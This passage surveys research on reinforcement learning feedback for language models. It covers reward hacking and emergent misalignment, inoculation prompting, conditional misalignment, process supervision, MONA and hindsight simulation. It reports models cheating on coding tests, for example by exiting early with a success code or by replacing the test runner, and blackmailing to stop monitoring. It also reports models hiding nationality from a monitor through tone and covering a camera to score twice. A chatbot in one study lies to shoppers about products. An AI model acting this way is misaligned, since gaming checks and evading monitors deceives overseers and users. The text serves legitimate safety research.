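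Demski and Turner can both be right about the deleted file. Suppose that on 95 per cent of attempts the assistant tidies out of concern for the files, and on the other 5 per cent it tidies to avoid complaints. If the reward is always the same for both motives, Youden's index for the choice between them is zero, so the average update doesn't shift the assistant towards either. The feedback can't remove the second motive, as Demski argues, but it doesn't strengthen it either.

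The balance changes if the second motive, avoiding complaints, is rewarded even slightly more. Suppose it is always rewarded, while concern for the files is rewarded 98 per cent of the time because the user sometimes complains about harmless changes. The index is now −0.02, and by the earlier formula the assistant would be acting mainly to avoid complaints after about 1,240 attempts. If the motive to avoid complaints had never occurred, the reward could not have strengthened it.

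### Cheating that spreads

These arguments do not settle whether rewarding an act also strengthens a broader disposition. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of this question that used reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the study's design. Anthropic's researchers told a model, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, about ways to cheat on coding tests, such as ending the program with a success code before any test had run. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded the cheating, and tested the model on unrelated questions and scenarios.

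The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious people and trying to undermine oversight. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When Anthropic's researchers added an instruction saying that reward hacking was acceptable during training, the models still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

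Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. They trained five copies under each condition and scored them on ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Models that learned to cheat without the reassuring instruction became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with it scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

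Both groups had the same tasks and earned rewards for the same kind of cheating. This is good evidence that the reward affected more than the tendency to cheat, and that the instruction changed what else the reward affected. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the instruction also changes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. For example, permission to cheat can make a model start cheating sooner.

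### The same examples with a different instruction

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce fixed examples, avoids this problem. Researchers can change the instruction and keep the examples the same. There is no evaluator, but each update raises the probability of the example's tokens, much as a policy-gradient update would if every token had an advantage of +1.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every training example came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary lower case.

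Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for the update to change. With an advantage of +1, the update raises the weight for an option by one minus the option's current probability. For example, if the model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time, the weight for Spanish rises by 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 95 per cent, the weight rises by only 0.05.

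The method also works on broader traits. Training a model on examples of insecure code can make it express hostile views on unrelated subjects. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to those examples, the model still learned to write insecure code but expressed hostile views much less often. The narrow habit and the broad trait could therefore be separated, even though the same examples taught both. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a similarly worded one that left out the error did not.

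Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. Adding instructions to the training prompts that asked for this kind of cheating made the model cheat less once the instructions were removed. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Instructions on unrelated subjects were much less effective.

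In four of five comparisons, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. This fits the explanation based on surprise. The fifth comparison is harder to explain, because the instructions prevented cheating in a model that they had never caused to cheat. They may have made cheating more likely but still too rare to appear in the samples. Wording also affects how well the method works. For a model learning to agree with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

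### What the model already associates with the act

If a reward for cheating strengthens whatever the model associates with cheating, changing that association should change what spreads. Jose and Stastny tested this in two ways.

In the first, the researchers trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Some of this misalignment was present before reinforcement learning, mainly in the scenario about the monitoring system, but the difference remained when they excluded that scenario. They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link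 between cheating and bad behaviour, even though the model described cheating favourably.

In the second, they created a new link with about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who prefer to judge ethical questions by consequences. Neither the documents alone nor learning to cheat alone made the model's ethical reasoning much more consequentialist, but the combination did, even though the reward had nothing to do with ethics. This is the most direct evidence that rewarding an act can strengthen an associated trait, though it comes from one model and one set of tasks.

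### When the cheating doesn't spread

Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have been less successful. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the models' instructions described the cheats, all four learned to cheat in most settings, but the wider misbehaviour varied from run to run. In the runs that relied on documents and in which the model learned to cheat, average misalignment was between 5.7 and 12.8 per cent, and most of the increase came from the scenario in which the model could frame a colleague. Inoculation gave no clear benefit. In a comparison of six instructions on one 7-billion-parameter model, versions given inoculating instructions had the highest misalignment in two scenarios.

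In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many kinds of tasks that allowed cheating, without giving them hints or documents. The models found many cheats, including replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and on Turner's account a reward could strengthen that kind of thought. Yet the models showed almost no new misbehaviour on the tests from Anthropic's study.

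Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models mostly learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. In unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried the first trick they came up with and then stopped. In a maze task, they exploited the scoring file when they came across it but seldom looked for it. A model with a strong general drive for reward should have searched harder.

They also tried the reverse of inoculation. They told an already trained model that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable, but continued to reward it for cheating. The cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but wider misbehaviour did not increase. This suggests that rewarding disobedience does not always strengthen a disposition to disobey.

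Both models can develop emergent misalignment, since they did so after supervised fine-tuning. The difference might come from the lack of hints and documents, since these may lead a model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of bad behaviour. It might also come from the variety of tasks, or from too little training. Golechha and colleagues suggest that some open models may not associate cheating with immorality as strongly as Anthropic's models do. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reports that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning also failed, so published results may make it look more common than it is.

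### A trait that depends on a cue

Inoculation may also hide a trait instead of preventing the model from learning it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction. Even prompts with the opposite meaning could trigger the misbehavior. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when the models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning.

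Dubiński and colleagues found a similar split when they mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. After training on a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions, but 22.3 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, as in the insecure code. They suggest that models can learn "conditional personas", characters that appear only in certain contexts.

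*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports the same weakness in a method that first teaches the model an invented word for a quarantined environment, then uses that word in the inoculating instructions. On one set of tests, the misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with a prompt that mentioned quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to bring a trait back when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor. This is a correlation in one family of models, so it doesn't establish that the internal state causes the trait to return.

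The experiments therefore support the claim that a reward can strengthen something broader than the rewarded act, but they don't show that it strengthens a goal. A model that frames a colleague after learning to cheat on tests may have acquired a lasting goal, or it may be imitating the sort of character that cheats, or following a rule that applies only when a prompt resembles its training. An evaluator who sees only the average score on a fixed set of prompts can't tell which explanation is right, and a rule that applies only to some prompts can leave that score unchanged.

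## Judging the decision instead of the result

The quality of a decision depends on what the decider knew at the time, while the result also depends on luck and on what other people do. A surgeon who weighs the risks sensibly and recommends an operation that 92 per cent of patients survive has made a good decision, even if the patient dies. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend has made a bad one, even if he gets home early. An evaluator who graded decisions on their merits would not punish a component for a mistake it didn't make.

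For the van, this would mean checking each call against a map instead of waiting at the depot. If the checker approves right calls with probability t and wrong calls with probability f, the navigator's Youden index is

J = t − f

This formula depends on the checker's errors, not the driver's. A checker who approves 90 per cent of right calls and 30 per cent of wrong ones gives an index of 0.6, even if the driver always disobeys. Rewarding arrivals gives an index of 2d − 1, which is also 0.6 when the driver obeys 80 per cent of the time. Below that rate of obedience, this checker teaches the navigator better than rewarding arrivals does, and above it, worse.

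### Outcome bias

Graders who know the result find it hard to ignore. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician went ahead with the operation. It succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in the other. The students knew the same odds as the physician, so they learned nothing more about the decision from the result.

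| Decision | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Ordering a worthless test | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Choosing one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 |
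| The same choice, but the test indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 |

On average, students rated the same decision 0.70 points higher when it led to a success. Each student rated both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the difference smaller.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* by showing each of 692 online participants only one version of the heart case. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was larger when the physician had made the decision (1.81 against 0.45) than when the patient had (1.76 against 0.90). Even the 44 participants who said the outcome shouldn't count rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Most of the others thought it should count, so for them the gap wasn't just an unintended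 error. The replication covered a single case. It also had no version without a result, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

Used as a reward, these ratings would mistakenly punish some decisions to operate, but would not reverse what the system learns overall. At a 92 per cent survival rate, the operation would earn 1.69 on average, so a death would have an advantage of −1.01 and a success +0.09. Over many patients, these advantages cancel out. Rare disasters are more misleading. If overtaking on a blind bend causes a crash once in 100 times, there is a 61 per cent chance that 50 trips will include no crash, in which case a trainer who sees only whether the car arrives will have rewarded the habit every time.

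Baron and Hershey think evaluators may sometimes take results into account. If the evaluator knows less than the decider did, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, and the result matters more when the decider has a reason to mislead the evaluator. Their experiments removed this justification by telling the students everything relevant.

### From grading answers to grading steps

In machine learning, the usual way to judge decisions on their merits is process supervision, in which the evaluator grades each step of an attempt. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared it with grading only the final answer. Outcome feedback was enough to get the final answers right, and it needed fewer labels. Models needed feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, to get the reasoning right as well. The paper's general rule is to grade outcomes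 when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to grade the process otherwise.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared three ways to train reward models, which score solutions. One used a large reward model's verdicts on each step, another used its verdict on the whole solution, and the third used only a check of the final answer. With anywhere from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, the reward models trained on step verdicts did best. Those trained on answer checks did worst, partly because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The paper notes that its mathematics problems may exaggerate this weakness, and treats the verdict on the whole solution as the fairer comparison. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports this work's best result as 78.2 per cent on the MATH benchmark. However, the comparison was between graders, and a good grader can become less accurate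 once a model is trained to maximise its scores.

Step labels also take a lot of human work. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central challenge for step graders as getting reliable labels without exhaustive human work. One common substitute is to re-run the attempt from each step and count the successes, but *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes this as unreliable, and as infeasible for agents on long, complex tasks. Another is to train a checker on final verdicts alone, as in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Both substitutes derive step grades from outcomes, so a partner's habitual mistakes can still reverse the grades.

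Step grading was widely used by 2025 and 2026, with mixed results. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers applications in mathematics, code and agents. But *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many designs tested on three model sizes and two datasets helped, including verdicts from a language model and rules that checked intermediate values. Designs that seemed plausible for one kind of task, such as linear algebra, did not carry over to another.

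Part of the problem is that graders reward the wrong things. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that these graders often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. Even failed attempts contain many correct steps before the first serious error, so the training data have more correct steps than incorrect ones, and the grader learns to score steps too highly. *CoLD* (2025) found that graders give longer steps higher scores regardless of whether they are correct. Scoring incorrect steps too highly raises f and slows learning. The length bias is more dangerous, because if a long wrong step scores higher than a short correct one, the model learns to write long wrong steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of this kind of exploitation when training relies directly on step scores.

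### Approving each step in advance

Even accurate step grades don't prevent bad strategies if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to block those later rewards. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The two kinds of credit for step t are:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …
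- MONA: rₜ + approvalₜ

As in TAMER, MONA's learner ignores all later rewards. The overseer looks ahead instead, and its approval is an estimate of how useful the step will be. That approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. A feudal manager who rewards a subordinate for obeying an order also disregards the final result, but MONA's overseer can approve a useful step that nobody ordered.

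Farquhar and colleagues first tried this on a model that wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward depended on passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA and the same rewards, it collected less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests, on average over ten training runs with each method. The researchers had instructed the model to start out as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

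In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's score dropped sharply. The MONA model's score barely changed, and it did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

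The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid nationality, so it hadn't learned to do this from the monitor. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

The third experiment used a simple grid with two blocks. The agent earned 1 for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. A camera ended the task when it detected a block going in, so an agent that first covered the camera's view could score twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, while agents trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, an agent with a one-step horizon often failed at the task. A somewhat longer horizon restored good performance without the cheating, even when the approval was very noisy.

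The rule against using real outcomes mattered in the loan task. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to tone. The agent had adapted to the copy's fixed responses, as the navigator adapts to a driver whose habits never change.

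MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A program that stores the expected answer to each test can still earn full reward, and so can a flattering reply. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because watching for cheating and correcting it still works well enough. They developed it for systems whose plans people can't reliably check.

### Judging after simulated consequences

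Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose the opposite, that evaluators should see the consequences before they judge. They studied a chatbot that advises a shopper on three products whose features only the chatbot knows. When trained on the shopper's immediate satisfaction, the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did, which pleased the shopper only until the television arrived.

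In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, another model predicts what the shopper will buy and simulates the result, such as finding out whether the television has the feature. The evaluator gives feedback only after seeing this result. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Even if a false claim persuades the shopper, it doesn't change the simulated television, so distorting the facts doesn't get the chatbot better feedback.

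A language model played both shopper and evaluator during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people, half with each chatbot, in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding whether to buy. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and chose whether to return it. Everyone then gave a second rating. Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

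| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Hindsight training also helped beyond shopping. It raised the average score on a benchmark of truthfulness in several tasks from 0.44 to 0.50, while the score with immediate feedback was 0.43. The shopping outcomes were easy to simulate, however, because a table listed every product's true features. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

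### Choosing between foresight and hindsight

The two proposals protect different kinds of evidence. The chatbot could distort the shopper's expectations but not the television's actual qualities. The model that wrote its own tests could distort the result, but it gained nothing in advance from making the tests easy. The table gives illustrative chances of reward for an honest action and a misleading one.

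| Case and time of judgement | Honest action | Misleading action | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping advice, judged at once | 60% | 90% | −0.3 |
| Shopping advice, judged after the purchase | 60% | 10% | +0.5 |
| Writing tests, judged in advance | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Writing tests, judged by whether the later program passes | 50% | 90% | −0.4 |

MONA can work even when the overseer doesn't notice the cheating, as the third row shows. An overseer who can't tell thorough tests from easy ones gives both the same approval, so training doesn't favour the easy ones. The later result does favour them, but MONA removes its influence on training. In the shopping case, however, the shopper's first impression favours the lie, so approval in advance would train the chatbot to deceive.

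Baron and Hershey's account of when results are legitimate evidence leads to the same division. A shopper knows less than the chatbot and has reason to distrust it, so the outcome is informative. An overseer who understands a plan and its odds learns less from the result, because what it adds is mostly luck or signs of success that the agent has arranged. Hindsight also exposes the evaluator to outcome bias, because a sound recommendation that works nine times in ten will sometimes fail in the simulation. Showing the evaluator several simulated outcomes instead of one would reduce this bias.

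Farquhar and colleagues argue against RLHS that hindsight may correct a single flattering answer but can reward a plan whose early steps corrupt the later evaluation. They would use foresight instead and rely on other methods to catch deceptive answers. Their concern matters little for advice that ends in a purchase when there is an independent record of what the customer bought. It matters much more for an agent that can edit its tests or influence its reviewer. A trainer could also combine hindsight and foresight, using independent outcomes to settle factual claims and requiring advance approval for any step that might change how the evaluator measures success.

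### Feedback in words

A trainer who tells the crew "the call was right, but the driver turned the wrong way" gives both members information an arrival score leaves out. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with written critiques from a much larger one. The model answered a problem, read the critique and tried again. The aim was to improve the first answer, since nobody would supply critiques in normal use.

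One method trains the model to give its revised answer straight away, and the other trains it to predict the critique. The table compares their first-answer accuracy with GRPO's.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with critiques and a second try | Learning the revised answer | Predicting the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
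| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Merely showing the model critiques during training helped on only one of the four tasks. Learning from revised answers worked much less well when each critique was replaced with a sentence saying whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a critique can give a hint as well as locate a mistake, and the larger model may have passed on some of its own knowledge. The gains in mathematics were also small.

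Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to turn written feedback into credit for each token without a stronger model. In their example, a model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The training program shows the model the feedback and recalculates how likely it would be to write each token of its original answer. The credit for a token is

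A = log [ P(token, given the feedback) / P(token, without it) ]

If the feedback lowers the probability of the "+ 1" that caused the mistake from 90% to 20%, that token gets −1.5, and tokens whose probability stays the same get 0. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same penalty.

On a set of 131 programming problems, this method reached 48.8 per cent, compared with 41.2 for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version that averaged the credit over each answer, so that every token got the same amount. It did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO, so the gain comes partly from the information in the feedback and partly from directing it at the right tokens.

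The method needs a model that can work out from the feedback what went wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did worse than GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) gives the general condition that the model must do better at the task with the feedback than without it. If the feedback attributes a failure to the wrong part, training can spread that error as precisely as it would a correct attribution. These experiments used single models, and a team of agents would need a critic that could reliably tell which agent was at fault.

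### When the grader is wrong about a step

The main objection to all these methods is that a grader may not recognize a good step. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An expert judging each move in advance would probably have penalized it, while a reward for winning could have reinforced it.

Such errors don't average out, because the grader makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a grader approves 95 per cent of familiar correct steps, 20 per cent of unfamiliar correct steps and 30 per cent of wrong steps. If one correct step in ten is unfamiliar, J is about 0.58 overall, which looks good. But J is −0.1 for the unfamiliar steps, so where only an unfamiliar step is correct, the model learns to take a wrong one.

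Language-model graders make this kind of mistake. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that they often mark harmless specialist notation as an error. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that trained step graders do poorly on problems harder than those in the standard sets, and worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. Stricter checking can still help overall. On 21 proofs, 10 invalid, a checker that examined each step classified more proofs correctly than one that judged the whole proof at once, mainly because it accepted fewer invalid proofs.

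One response is to evaluate the grader as well. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a proof checker rewarded for predicting the score an expert would give. When grading a flawed proof, the checker could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaws, so it had a credit assignment problem of its own. The developers trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and its feedback made the checker's reports more faithful.

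Another response is to replace judgement with a mechanical check where possible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) breaks a task into operations and checks whether the output of each has the declared form. This check doesn't penalize a method for being unfamiliar, but it can't detect a correctly formed output that is wrong for the task.

Graders can also withhold judgment when they are unsure. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) penalizes only the thoughts in a failed attempt that led directly to the wrong answer, which spares promising ideas that the model didn't finish. For code, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method that adds a score for reasoning only when the final program works. If that score is never negative, a working program with unfamiliar reasoning always earns more than a failed one. The method reintroduces some dependence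 on outcomes, so it suits tasks with trustworthy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting the agent explain its step before the overseer judges it, since people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have devised. But a persuasive explanation can also win approval for a bad step. The researchers accept that MONA would probably not have found AlphaGo's move, but point out that Go has a perfect measure of success. When the measure is flawed, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be exploiting the flaw, and the overseer often can't tell which. In the loan experiment, the agent scored above the honest maximum by discriminating.

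A learner trained with advance approval can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do from the next situation onwards, the learner does at least as well as the expert in every situation. It can therefore choose moves the expert would never have considered, as long as the expert would know how to continue from them.
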